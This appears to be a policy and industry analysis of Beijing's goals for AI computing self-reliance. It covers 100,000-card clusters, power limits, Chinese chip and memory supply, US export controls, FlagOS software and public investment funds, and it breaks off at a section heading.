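Engineers regularly save the state of the model, called a checkpoint, so that after a failure the cluster loses only the work done since the last checkpoint. More frequent checkpoints reduce the work that has to be repeated, but each one takes time to save. The best interval between them is roughly the square root of twice the product of the saving time and the average time between failures.

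If the cluster stops every 30 minutes and a checkpoint takes one minute, it should save its progress about every eight minutes. It would still lose about a quarter of its time to saving and repeated work, not counting restarts. If a checkpoint took ten seconds, the best interval would be about three minutes and the loss about a tenth. Faster storage can therefore add as much useful computing as thousands of extra cards.

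Operators have to make repairs while the rest of the cluster keeps working. Sugon wants its next management system to diagnose routine faults within 30 minutes. At a failure rate like Meta's, a 100,000-card job that stopped for 30 minutes after each fault would be idle about half the time. Operators therefore need spare cards and software that can switch to them within minutes. Sugon says its 640-card supernode has passed a stability test of more than 30 days. This is encouraging, but a full-size cluster has more than 150 times as many cards.

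### Sugon 8000

Sugon built the Zhengzhou cluster quickly. It began trial operation on 5 February 2026 with more than 30,000 Chinese accelerator cards and reached 60,000 on 14 April, according to the World Internet Conference (2026), an international organisation based in Beijing. The remaining 40,000 followed in less than three months. Sugon was able to move fast partly because it could repeat the same design. According to its stock-exchange filing, the first 30,000 cards were arranged as three clusters of about 10,000. By the spring, the network was serving six such clusters.

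Li Bin, a senior vice president of Sugon, told Yang at the site that the cluster uses six types of Chinese chip. One supplier is the Chinese chip designer Hygon, according to Sugon's announcement, *曙光8000正式落成，国产AI基础设施正式迈入十万卡时代* (今日热点网, 2026). The cluster can calculate with both the 64-bit numbers that many scientific simulations need and the much shorter ones common in AI. The chips sit in a clear liquid that boils as it absorbs their heat, and the vapour carries the heat away. This saves electricity. It also keeps the temperature steady, which Li says makes the components more reliable.

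Scientific computing is an important use of the cluster. Sugon says engineers have adapted more than 300 applications to the system, in fields such as new materials, drug discovery, astronomy and weather. More than 70 of them can run on 10,000 cards at once. The company's examples include simulations of protein folding and of water at the scale of a trillion atoms. According to CCTV News, China's national planning agency confirmed in August that the cluster was operating, and an engineer there said it was supporting more than 300 kinds of computing task.

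These results show that Chinese suppliers can assemble and run 100,000 cards, but not that a company can train one large model on all of them. Ten thousand cards are only a tenth of the system. Many physical simulations are also easier to split up than AI training, because each part of the simulated space mainly exchanges data with its neighbours, while a training job has to combine corrections from the whole cluster at every step.

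When the cluster opened, Li told Yang that no large model could yet run on 100,000 cards, and that using that many would hardly improve a model's performance without further engineering. Sugon and leading Chinese model companies had completed full training runs at the 10,000-card level, and Li said they would have to improve the algorithms together to go further. His account deserves more weight than the company's announcement, because an executive has little reason to understate what his own product can do. In the announcement, the company said that all-domestic systems of this size had completed a full cycle of verification in technology, applications and services.

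Even if a cluster cannot yet train one model on all its cards, different teams can share it, and it can run finished models for many users at once because most of their requests do not depend on one another. Sugon 8000 already offers more than 400 models this way. Li said that not every use needs 100,000 cards, and that operators should first consider demand and energy supply. As worded, Beijing's target could mean either a large pool of computing or a single machine for training the most advanced models.

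### Beijing's computing capacity

Beijing added 38,000 P of computing capacity in 2025, bringing its total to 60,000 P by the end of the year, according to the Beijing Municipal Government. An earlier city computing plan, summarised in China Policy's *Beijing is stepping up AI hub ambitions*, had aimed for 45,000 P in 2025. It also aimed for entirely domestic AI infrastructure by 2027, a somewhat stronger goal than the January target of "basically" achieving self-reliance.

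Individual clusters in the city have been much smaller than 100,000 cards. In March 2025 the largest had just over 10,000 P, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's Largest Single Intelligent Computing Cluster Unveiled* (2025). Reaching that speed would take between about 9,000 and 20,000 of the Chinese cards in the first table.

The biggest step in 2026 was the opening of what city planners call Beijing's largest domestic supernode computing centre. In October 新京报 reported the opening along with 30,000 P of new capacity in the first three quarters. The report doesn't make clear whether the centre supplied all of this capacity or the figure covers the whole city. Even if the centre supplied all of it, it would probably have between 27,000 and 61,000 cards. For it to have 100,000, each card would have to provide only 0.3 P, which would be slow even compared with Sugon's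 system.

The city wants to reach 200,000 P by 2027, as Zhang Jinrui of the Bureau of Economy and Information Technology said at a press conference in January, according to CGTN (2026). National capacity is growing quickly too:

| Date | Beijing | China |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | About 22,000 P (implied by later figures) | 725,300 P |
| End of 2025 | 60,000 P | 1,590,000 P |
| End of June 2026 | No figure | 2,185,000 P |
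| End of September 2026 | About 90,000 P (2025 total plus new capacity) | No figure |
| Goal for 2027 | 200,000 P | No figure |
| Goal for 2030 | No figure | 9,800,000 P |

The market research firm IDC estimated the national figure for 2024, and Sugon cites that estimate in its filing. The 2025 figure comes from the National Data Administration, as reported in CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), and the mid-2026 total comes from CCTV News. The industry ministry set the 2030 goal in September in its five-year plan for information and communications, according to 央视网's *十万卡集群将越来越多！事关国产算力，重磅部署* (2026). In the same plan, the ministry called for an "orderly" rollout of clusters with 10,000, 100,000 or more cards.

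Beijing had less than 4 percent of China's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, although it had about 38 percent of the core AI industry by the ministry's count. In the first half of 2026, the country added nearly ten times as much capacity as Beijing had. The city's AI companies must be getting much of their computing from elsewhere. For instance, TechNode reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, runs on Alibaba's supernodes in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia.

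To reach 200,000 P by the end of 2027, Beijing needs another 110,000 P in 15 months. At the pace of the first three quarters of 2026, it would add only about 50,000 P. A cluster of 100,000 Ascend 950 cards would supply about 98,000 P, most of what it needs. A cluster of the same size with cards like those in Sugon's 10,240-card system would supply about 49,000 P. The city therefore has a practical reason to build the large cluster, preferably with fast cards.

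The city also subsidises companies' computing. According to CGTN, the subsidies have cut computing costs by more than 15 percent for nearly 100 companies since 2023. CGTN says they total more than 7 billion yuan, but China Daily (2026) gives over 700 million for the same programme. The smaller figure is much more plausible, because if 7 billion yuan covered around 15 percent of these costs, fewer than 100 companies would have spent about 47 billion yuan on computing in three years.

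### Electricity and the limits on data centres

A 100,000-card cluster needs about as much electricity as a large factory. Sugon's cooling system supports up to 750 kilowatts in a cabinet of 640 cards, so each card can use at most about 1.2 kilowatts, including its share of the other equipment. At that limit, 100,000 cards would draw 117 megawatts.

Cooling and other losses add to the electricity the computers use. Engineers measure them by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total electricity a data centre uses divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. A data centre with no such losses would have a PUE of 1. Sugon says the Zhengzhou cluster has a PUE of 1.04, which would bring its total to about 122 megawatts. At 1.40, the figure for Beijing's existing data centres in 2025, the same computers would need 164 megawatts.

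Running at 122 megawatts all year, the cluster would consume about 1.1 billion kilowatt-hours. Beijing expects to bring in at least 49 billion kilowatt-hours of renewable electricity from other regions in 2026, according to 新京报. The cluster would need about 2 percent of that, which is a lot for a single site but clearly an amount the city can supply. But future chips will need more power. Sugon is preparing for chips that use 3 kilowatts each, and 100,000 of those would draw over 300 megawatts.

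Chinese chips also tend to need more electricity for the same work. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, estimated that an earlier Huawei supernode used 2.6 times as much electricity per operation as Nvidia's comparable system. They considered this less of a handicap in China, where power is abundant. It matters more in Beijing because the city restricts how data centres use energy.

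The restrictions appear in the city's digital-economy plan for 2026 to 2030, *北京市“十五五”时期数字经济发展规划* (2026), which came out in September. Existing data centres have to lower their PUE from 1.40 to below 1.35 by 2030. This is the only binding target among the plan's 12 indicators, but it is modest, since it would cut total electricity use for the same computing by less than 4 percent. The city's earlier computing plan set a target of less than 1.25 for refurbished centres, and the industry ministry wants new large centres across the country to get below 1.2 by 2030. The new plan also requires new AI computing centres to use only renewable electricity. A non-binding target is to produce 20 million tokens per kilowatt-hour in 2030, four times as many as in 2025.

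In 2026 Beijing planned to refurbish 40 existing data centres and charge more for electricity at those that use more energy than the standards allow, CGTN reports. A new cluster with cooling like Sugon's would easily meet the PUE limits. Finding enough renewable power would be harder in Beijing than in Inner Mongolia or Hebei, the surrounding province, where wind and solar farms are much closer.

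### Whether Beijing has a cluster, and where it could stand

By early December 2026, Beijing's cluster appeared to be at the planning stage, with no confirmed site or builder. The September plan names neither. It calls for the city to raise its "ability to build" clusters of 100,000 cards, a weaker commitment than the January target. The city could meet this commitment by improving its testing facilities and suppliers, without putting 100,000 cards in one place.

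The first candidate is Sugon's second system. On the day the Zhengzhou cluster opened, Sugon and the Beijing Institute of AI for Science agreed to start developing and building another all-domestic machine with 100,000 cards, according to AI云科技汇's *首个全国产十万卡超智融合算力系统落成，同步启动第二套研制、建设* (2026). Neither that report nor Yang's interview with Li gives a location. The institute is based in Beijing, so a site in or near the city is plausible, but research institutes can easily use computers hundreds of kilometres away.

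JD Cloud, the cloud-computing arm of the Beijing online retailer JD.com, announced the other candidate in September. It plans a cluster of 100,000 accelerators from Moore Threads, also a Beijing company, for training and running models and for embodied AI, according to TechNode (2026). The TechNode article mentions neither a site nor a completion date. The project would suit the city's plan well because Beijing firms would provide both the chips and the cloud service, but JD could build it somewhere outside the city with cheaper electricity.

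The city has not said whether a cluster outside its borders would count, but its own policy suggests that one might. The September plan describes a supply system that starts inside the city, draws more capacity from outside and manages everything together. A project called the "Galaxy" computing corridor is to place very large clusters in the Beijing districts of Yanqing and Changping, Wuqing in Tianjin, the Hebei cities of Zhangjiakou and Langfang, and Inner Mongolia and Shanxi. By October the corridor had 31 key computing-centre projects, according to 新京报. If one of them reached 100,000 cards and mainly served Beijing companies, city officials would have a reasonable case for counting it. The case for counting Sugon 8000 is much weaker, because it is in Zhengzhou, outside the corridor, and serves users across the country.

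Beijing's companies could use a remote cluster despite the distance. The plan limits delay to 1 millisecond within the city, 3 milliseconds in the surrounding area and 5 milliseconds in the west, all too short for a person waiting for a chatbot's answer to notice. But for cards working on the same training step, 3 milliseconds is a long delay, more than 3,000 times that in Sugon's network. If the city reached 100,000 cards only by adding up those at several sites in the corridor, it would have the computing capacity of a large cluster but would find it much harder to train a single model on all of them.

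## Chip supply and the software to replace Nvidia's

The 100,000-card cluster is part of Beijing's wider target of "basically" achieving self-reliance in computing. Yang Xiuling set no threshold for self-reliance, so the city could judge its success in several ways. The easiest test is the share of Chinese cards in its computing capacity. A stricter test is whether Chinese suppliers can make every important part of those cards, so that no foreign government can cut off the supply. AI companies would probably care most about whether they can train and run their best models on Chinese cards at a reasonable cost.

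Beijing could reach a high Chinese share of its computing capacity just by buying Chinese cards from now on. It had 60,000 P of capacity at the end of 2025 and wants 200,000 P by 2027. If everything it added were Chinese, the share would reach 70 percent even if every older card were foreign. Making all the parts in China is much harder. A card from a Beijing designer may still depend on South Korean memory and on a factory that uses American, Dutch and Japanese machines.

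### The companies that supply the cards

Suppliers shipped about 2 million AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, and only a third came from Nvidia, according to IDC figures in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026). IDC separates graphics processing units (GPUs), which can run many kinds of program, from more specialised AI accelerators.

| Supplier | Shipments in China, first half of 2026 | Share | Change from a year earlier |
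|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 678,000 | 34% | Down 44% |
| Huawei | 572,000 | 28% | Up 86% |
| Alibaba's T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon together | About 393,000 | 20% | No figure |
| GPU makers other than Nvidia | About 313,000 | 16% | No figure |
| All others | About 51,000 | 3% | No figure |

The approximate numbers follow from IDC's totals, assuming that IDC counts none of Huawei's products as GPUs. 中金在线's *AI芯片行业* (2026) puts the Chinese share above 60 percent, which fits the table if foreign companies such as AMD sold a few of the remaining cards.

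Total supply has hardly grown, though. GPU shipments fell by about 26 percent while shipments of other accelerators rose by about 80 percent, for a combined increase of about 5 percent. Chinese cards have so far mostly filled the gap that Nvidia left. IDC expects 19 percent growth for the whole year, so it must be counting on a much stronger second half.

Cambricon, Moore Threads and Baidu's chip company, Kunlunxin, are three of the main Chinese chip designers, and all are in Beijing. Hygon has its registered office in neighbouring Tianjin, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX are in Shanghai, and Huawei, by far the largest, is in Shenzhen. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, expects Huawei and Beijing-based Cambricon to dominate the country's AI server market.

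Huawei ships about 95,000 cards a month, so it could easily supply a cluster of 100,000. Moore Threads, the supplier for JD Cloud's planned cluster of that size, would find it much harder. All the GPU makers other than Nvidia, a group that should include Moore Threads, Hygon and MetaX, shipped 313,000 cards in six months, and JD's cluster would take about a third of that.

Card counts also make Chinese suppliers look stronger than they are, because their cards are generally slower. Somala and Bye (2026) instead compare total computing power, the number of chips multiplied by the performance of each, in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* They expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much as Nvidia. Nvidia sells to the whole world, so the gap within China is far smaller, but the comparison shows that Huawei has little spare capacity if Chinese demand keeps rising.

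### Manufacturing

Most Chinese AI chip designers have no factories of their own and now rely largely on SMIC, China's biggest contract chipmaker, which is based in Shanghai and has large factories in Beijing. About 15 designers are competing for SMIC's limited 7-nanometre-class capacity, according to *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026). Liang and Li consider this shortage a more immediate obstacle to replacing Nvidia than chip design.

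Taiwan's TSMC began mass production at 7 nanometres in 2018 and has since moved to much finer processes. SMIC can't easily follow because export controls prevent it from buying extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns. It has to build up those patterns in several passes with older machines. Each extra pass takes time and can introduce defects.

Defects matter a great deal for AI chips because the chips are so large. A standard 300-millimetre wafer, the silicon disc on which factories print chips, has room for about 90 chips of 600 square millimetres. A simple estimate of the share that work, known as the yield, is:

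Yield = e^(−chip area × defects per unit of area)

With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 55 percent of the chips work, or about 49 per wafer. With 0.2 defects, 30 percent work, or about 27 per wafer. Supplying 100,000 cards with two such chips each would take about 4,000 wafers at the lower defect rate and 7,400 at the higher one. SMIC can therefore increase supply a lot by improving its process, without building another factory. These defect rates are illustrations, not SMIC's own, and manufacturers can also rescue some faulty chips by switching off the damaged parts.

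For now, large customers get priority for SMIC's advanced capacity. 钛媒体's *华为43%，寒武11%*, a contributor's article, estimates that Huawei has secured 43 percent of that capacity for 2026 and Cambricon 11 percent. If 15 companies share the lines, the other 13, including Moore Threads and Kunlunxin, would get an average of 3.5 percent each, or less if SMIC also uses the capacity for other products. Even Huawei admitted in September that chip supply could not keep up, according to Peddie (2026) in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*.

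### Memory and packaging

An AI card also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and exchanges data with it over more than a thousand short connections. Without HBM, a fast processor would spend much of its time waiting for data.

If a model uses 50 billion parameters for each token, stored at one byte each, the processor has to read 50 gigabytes per token. Huawei's 2025 roadmap listed a memory speed of 1.6 terabytes a second for the cheaper version of the Ascend 950 and 4 terabytes for the version for training and text generation. For a single user, the two versions could produce at most 32 and 80 tokens a second, compared with 96 for Nvidia's H200, which has a memory speed of 4.8 terabytes a second. Operators get far more tokens from each card by serving many users with each read of the parameters, but memory speed usually remains the limit.

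HBM is probably the weakest link in the Chinese supply chain. Wccftech considers it a bigger bottleneck for Huawei than processors, and reports that the company has relied on Samsung memory stockpiled before the export controls. Chinese memory makers have had a record year, but *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that none yet produces HBM in volume. Huawei ships cards with own-brand HBM but has not named the manufacturer. If a Chinese factory makes this memory, the most serious gap is already closing, but if it comes from old foreign stock, Huawei's growth could stall when the stock runs out.

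China's main hope for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is CXMT, a memory maker based in Hefei. DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reports that CXMT has delivered samples of HBM3, a generation that leading producers introduced in 2022, to Huawei. Analysts put CXMT three to four years behind those producers. It had planned mass production for 2026, but Mujtaba's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reports a delay to the second half of the year. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) attributes the delays to technical barriers and to requirements to use local suppliers, which are themselves part of the drive for self-reliance.

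CXMT has enough ordinary memory production to build on. Its capacity rose from 100,000 wafers a month at the start of 2024 to 290,000 at the end of 2025, according to CRN Asia's *China's memory makers are playing a long game and it's working*. But ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* explains that HBM needs good memory chips, a base chip that routes signals in and out of the stack, and packaging that joins the layers, each with its own bottleneck. Tom's Hardware expects volume production of Chinese HBM3 in 2026 or 2027, but warns that these later assembly steps could limit output even if the memory chips are good enough.

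Packaging matters again when a factory mounts the finished HBM and the processor side by side on a common base. A fault at this stage can waste a good processor and several stacks of scarce memory. Beijing's digital-economy plan lists advanced packaging among its research priorities, along with chiplets, which are small chips that work together as one large one. Under its AI plan of January 2026, Yizhuang is to link chip design, manufacturing, packaging, testing and computing within the zone, according to GMT8 Press' *Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area* (2026).

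### US export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though it has changed its policy several times. In January 2026 it began to consider licences case by case for Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip, and it approved sales to ten Chinese companies. Eligible chips passed through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China and were subject to a 25 percent tariff. In late 2026 the United States still banned sales of Nvidia's newer B300 data-centre chip to China.

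Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had sold 2.4 billion dollars' worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October but was no longer shipping them (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

Two days later the United States also restricted remote use of its chips. Chinese companies can rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, and the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), describes the new rule as a way to stop them from using such rentals to get around the export controls. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting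 GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. In FP8 this comes to 1,500 P, or only about 750 H200 cards.

Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also extends licence requirements for the chips themselves to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. If the US government enforces all this strictly, companies such as ByteDance, the Beijing-based owner of TikTok, will need more computing power inside China.

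Another part of the rule could make that computing harder to supply. It gives chip factories and packaging companies outside China fewer ways to show that an advanced chip is not meant for a data centre, depending on where the chip's designer or its parent company is based. Chinese designers that still hoped to use TSMC will probably find that harder, and some may join the queue at SMIC. US policy therefore increases demand for Chinese chips while making it difficult for Chinese factories to meet it.

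### China's own limits on Nvidia chips

China's national government is also keeping Nvidia chips out. About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November because the government had not approved large-scale imports, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. At roughly 30,000 dollars apiece, the stored chips would cost 18 billion dollars, more than seven times Nvidia's licensed sales for the latest quarter, so either Nvidia shipped most of them earlier or the estimate is too high.

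An H200 is about twice as fast as an Ascend 950 in FP8. If the stockpile does hold 600,000 H200s, it would match about 1.2 million Ascend 950s, twice as many cards as Huawei shipped in the first half of the year. Chinese officials are giving up a lot of computing capacity in the short term to protect the market for domestic chips.

Chinese officials are making some exceptions for training. In July they told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models but should give Chinese processors priority for inference, the running of finished models. Total approvals might stay below 200,000 chips. This division makes sense because inference is easier to move to a new chip, and the inference work gives Chinese suppliers a large market while they improve. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, adds that each company must keep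 most of its US-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland. The new American rule on remote access could make those chips harder to use.

Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products. In late October, one seller was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500s, a weaker graphics card that US rules allow, at a total list price of over 35 billion dollars (Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026)).

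Most of those orders will go unfilled. 권 (2026) reports in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* that Chinese orders for the card total more than 6 million, while Nvidia can make at most 3 million for the whole world next year. Nvidia has told some customers to expect only 5 to 10 percent of what they ordered. Buyers often inflate their orders when they expect rationing, so 6 million surely overstates real demand. But in 2025 the same companies turned down a similar card, the RTX 6000D, as poor value. Their change of mind suggests that Chinese suppliers cannot yet meet the demand for inference that the government has reserved for them.

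### Why programs for Nvidia chips do not run on other chips

A company that buys Chinese cards needs software for them, and most AI software was developed on Nvidia's CUDA. Nvidia released CUDA in 2007 to let programmers use its graphics chips for general calculation. It includes an extension of the C++ programming language, a compiler that translates programs into instructions for the chip, and libraries of fast, ready-made routines.

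Most AI developers never write CUDA code. They describe a model in a framework such as PyTorch, which breaks it into standard operations called operators, such as multiplying two matrices. For each operator, the framework calls a small program called a kernel. On an Nvidia card, the kernel divides the work among thousands of threads that run at the same time, and other Nvidia libraries handle communication between cards.

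The compiled kernels consist of instructions that run only on Nvidia chips. Moore Threads offers tools for translating the original code, but a translated kernel can be very slow, because programmers tune kernels to details of the hardware, such as how much data fits in the chip's fast memory. Nvidia's chips run threads in groups of 32, whereas Huawei's Ascend chips are built around large units for matrix calculations and need the work arranged differently, so a kernel that keeps an Nvidia chip busy may leave an Ascend chip mostly idle.

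Even correct kernels can give slightly different results, because computers round after each step and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Engineers have to check that these differences do not build up over many weeks of training and spoil the model. A company that already has working Nvidia software may reasonably decide that a cheaper card is not worth the months of testing.

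### How FlagOS tries to solve this

China has many chip makers, and each type of chip needs its own kernels. If a framework needs 500 operators and there are 25 types of chip, programmers have to write and maintain 12,500 kernels. FlagOS, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), is designed to let programmers write each operator once and have a compiler adapt it to each chip. This reduces the work to 500 operators and 25 compiler versions, although each compiler version is a big job.

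Ecns.cn's *The 2025 Artificial Intelligence Computing Conference Held in Beijing* (2025) describes three of its four main parts, which BAAI released in version 1.5 in September 2025 with support from Yang's commission. The fourth is the compiler, FlagTree.

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| FlagGems | A shared library of operators, written mostly in Triton, an open-source language from OpenAI |
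| FlagTree | A compiler that turns those operators into instructions for different chips |
| FlagCX | A communication library that lets cards exchange data, including cards of different makes |
| FlagScale | A framework that splits training and inference across many cards |

When a developer runs a PyTorch model on Cambricon cards, FlagScale divides the work among them. PyTorch calls the operators in FlagGems, FlagTree compiles them for Cambricon's hardware, and FlagCX passes the results between cards. The developer should not have to rewrite the model to move it to Hygon cards.

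A shared library may run slower than hand-tuned code, because an engineer who knows one chip well can usually write a faster kernel for it than a general compiler produces. If the shared operators ran at 80 percent of the speed of hand-tuned ones, a cluster of 100,000 cards would do the work of 80,000. Developers can replace the few operators that take most of the time with special versions for each chip, but every replacement brings back some of the work that FlagOS was meant to save.

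### The FlagOS tests

BAAI presented its main results in March 2026 at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing. 纯钧 (2026) reports in *智源研究院携众智 FlagOS 亮相中关村论坛* that engineers had used FlagOS to complete the whole training process on chips from six makers: Cambricon, Kunlunxin, Moore Threads, Hygon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX. They trained a specified language model on each maker's chips and found that the results closely matched those from the leading international platform, presumably Nvidia's. The close match is good evidence that rounding differences and faulty operators did not spoil the training.

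The engineers also used five clusters of 1,000 cards, some with a single make of chip and some with a mixture. They trained a 32-billion-parameter multimodal model, which handles images or other media as well as text, on Hygon cards. They trained several large models on a MetaX cluster and a model for embodied AI on a Moore Threads cluster. BAAI described the Hygon cluster's scaling and stability as excellent, but the report has no figures for speed, utilisation or failures.

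All these results come from the organisation that leads FlagOS. A useful independent test would train the same model on the same cards twice, once with FlagOS and once with the chip maker's own software, and compare the tokens processed per second. It would then add cards to measure how much speed the system loses. Yizhuang plans to support a national centre for testing AI software and hardware, which could run such a test.

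Training on 100,000 cards is also much harder than training on 1,000. A model with 32 billion parameters takes about 512 gigabytes of memory to train, at a typical 16 bytes per parameter for the parameter itself and related values. One copy fits on perhaps one or two dozen cards, and the groups of cards holding each copy mostly exchange averaged corrections. A trillion-parameter model needs about 30 times as much memory, so engineers have to split each copy across hundreds of cards, which creates much more traffic between them. Failures also become more frequent with more cards. At the rate Meta reported, a run on 1,000 cards would stop about once every two days, and one on 100,000 about every half hour.

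The amount of calculation differs even more. Training the 32-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, for example, would take about 1.9 × 10^23 operations. The trillion-parameter run in the previous section takes more than 600 times as many.

Mixed clusters are harder still. If half the cards are twice as fast as the rest and every card gets the same amount of work, the fast ones spend half their time waiting. FlagScale has to give the faster cards more work, and FlagCX has to connect cards that use different communication software. Large Chinese clusters do mix chips (Sugon 8000 has six types), so buyers already have the problem BAAI is working on.

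The six makers do not include Huawei, which supplies more cards than any other Chinese company. FlagOS supports 25 chips from 16 makers in some form, so it may well support Huawei's. But Huawei also has its own software, CANN, and aims to make its Ascend chips run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026). If most Chinese developers settle on CANN, Beijing will depend less on Nvidia but more on a single Chinese company, Huawei.

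### The open-source action

FlagOS is the clearest project in the action plan's eighth line of work, on open-source software and openness. The action plan sets no numerical target for this work, but the digital-economy plan gives more detail. The city wants to build a platform where developers around the world can work together, and to encourage companies to release models, AI agents and datasets in Beijing first. It also plans incentives for contributors and checks on the security and ownership of open-source code. A second system, LinkeeOS, is meant to do roughly for AI agents what FlagOS does for chips.

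Open source suits Beijing because no single chip maker can easily create an alternative to Nvidia's CUDA. Developers write for the platform with the most users, and their software attracts more users to it. If Cambricon, Moore Threads and Kunlunxin share their operators and tools, each gains software it could not afford to develop alone. Model companies can help by adapting their open models to Chinese chips before release, so that buyers of those chips can use the models on release day.

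However, a chip maker with a strong product may prefer to keep customers on its own system, because shared software makes it easy for them to switch to another company's cards. The city can push chip makers to cooperate by favouring compatible cards in the projects it funds. China Daily reports that the city has already brought more than 30 firms, including China Mobile and the server maker IEIT Systems, into a group called the "Beijing Solution" to build and use supernodes.

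Open-source software still leaves some foreign dependence, since PyTorch and Triton both began at American companies. Nobody can take back code that is already public, but Chinese developers might have to maintain their own versions if cooperation broke down. For chips, the city supports RISC-V, an open set of basic processor instructions that any company can use without buying a licence.

### Whether Beijing can be self-reliant by the end of 2027

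To become self-reliant, the city of Beijing needs enough adequate cards, even if they don't match Nvidia's, and it has about one more year of growing production to get them. Analysts suggest that Chinese companies will come to supply 90 percent of the domestic market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Huawei has brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters. Its 2025 roadmap had scheduled the chip for the end of 2027, so Beijing may now be able to install some before the deadline.

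Chinese policy is also unusually well coordinated. American Affairs argues that China has responded forcefully and effectively to the chip controls, and describes increasingly close ties between hardware makers and AI developers. The shipment figures support this, since Chinese suppliers took most of the market within about a year. The restrictions on Nvidia caused much of this shift, but that hardly weakens the case, because both governments may well keep them in place until 2028.

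The main argument against success is that Nvidia still leads in training the most advanced models, even though Chinese chips have passed half of the market (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). Officials implicitly accept this when they let companies import H200s for training. Somala and Bye think Huawei will improve substantially by 2030 but is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia, because export controls limit what it most needs to grow. If demand for computing rises faster than SMIC's output, Beijing's companies could become less self-sufficient even as they install more Chinese cards.

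By the end of 2027, the city will probably be able to say that most of its new computing capacity is Chinese and that most everyday AI services can run on it. Officials may well count this as meeting the target, since the word "basically" is so loose. Independence from foreign suppliers is unlikely by then. It would require CXMT or another Chinese company to go from samples to mass production of HBM in about a year, and SMIC would still depend on foreign machines.

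## Public funds, new unicorns and stock-market listings

Chip designers and model developers often lose money for years before they earn any, so Beijing's action plan also sets three targets for capital. By about the start of 2028 the city wants more than 200 billion yuan in industrial investment funds, more than 20 new AI unicorns and more than 10 new listed AI companies. If all goes well, public money leads to the other two:

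1. A public fund buys shares in a young company.
2. Private investors follow, in the same funding round or in later ones.
3. The price they pay implies that the whole company is worth over 1 billion US dollars, which makes it a unicorn.
4. The company lists on a stock exchange.
5. The fund sells its shares and invests the money in other young companies.

Beijing's AI companies raised more than three times as much money in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025, according to the city's figures. The unicorn and listing targets look reachable as long as investors stay interested, though the city's own funds may deserve only a little of the credit.

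### Incubators

Many of these companies start in incubators, which give young firms office space, services and contacts. 北京青年报 lists three AI incubators, in districts such as Haidian and Yizhuang. The best known is the AI Origin Community, which now has more than 300 AI firms. Its leading example is Zhipu, a model developer that came out of a Tsinghua University laboratory and grew at the incubator. A more typical tenant is 共绩算力, which distributes computing power as a grid distributes electricity and has grown from three people to more than 50.

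The city also wants to help much smaller businesses. Its July measures on AI agents support "one-person companies", whose founders use AI to do work that would otherwise need staff. 新京报 reports that the city plans to develop at least ten communities for such companies and to support more than 500 one-person companies and other innovators. Few one-person companies will ever need a large investor, so the programme will probably increase the number of AI firms more than the number of unicorns.

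### How a government investment fund works

A government investment fund is usually a partnership. The city promises part of the money, often through a state-owned investment company, and other investors promise the rest. A manager chooses which companies to invest in, in return for a yearly fee and a share of any profit. Investors hand over their money only when the manager needs it, so a fund's official size can be much larger than the amount it has spent. Some funds buy shares in companies directly, and others put money into smaller funds with their own managers and outside investors.

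Under rules China's finance ministry issued in 2015, all the investors in such a fund share its losses, and the government can lose no more than it put in. The government may give up some of its profit to attract other investors, but it must not promise them their money back. If the city provided 4 billion yuan of a 10-billion-yuan fund that lost 3 billion, and the partners shared the loss in proportion to their investments, the city would lose 1.2 billion and the others 1.8 billion. The city does not appear to have published the terms of its own AI fund, so outsiders cannot tell how its partners would divide a loss.

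Losses on individual companies are normal. If a fund holds 64 equal stakes, of which 40 become worthless and 20 return only their cost, the last four must return an average of 11 times their cost for the fund to break even. The fund therefore needs a few very big winners and enough time to wait for them. Beijing's government funds run for 15 years, according to 中国证券报's *人工智能竞逐赛重构区域经济版图* (2025), while private venture funds in China often have to return their investors' money within seven to ten.

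### The city's AI fund and its leverage

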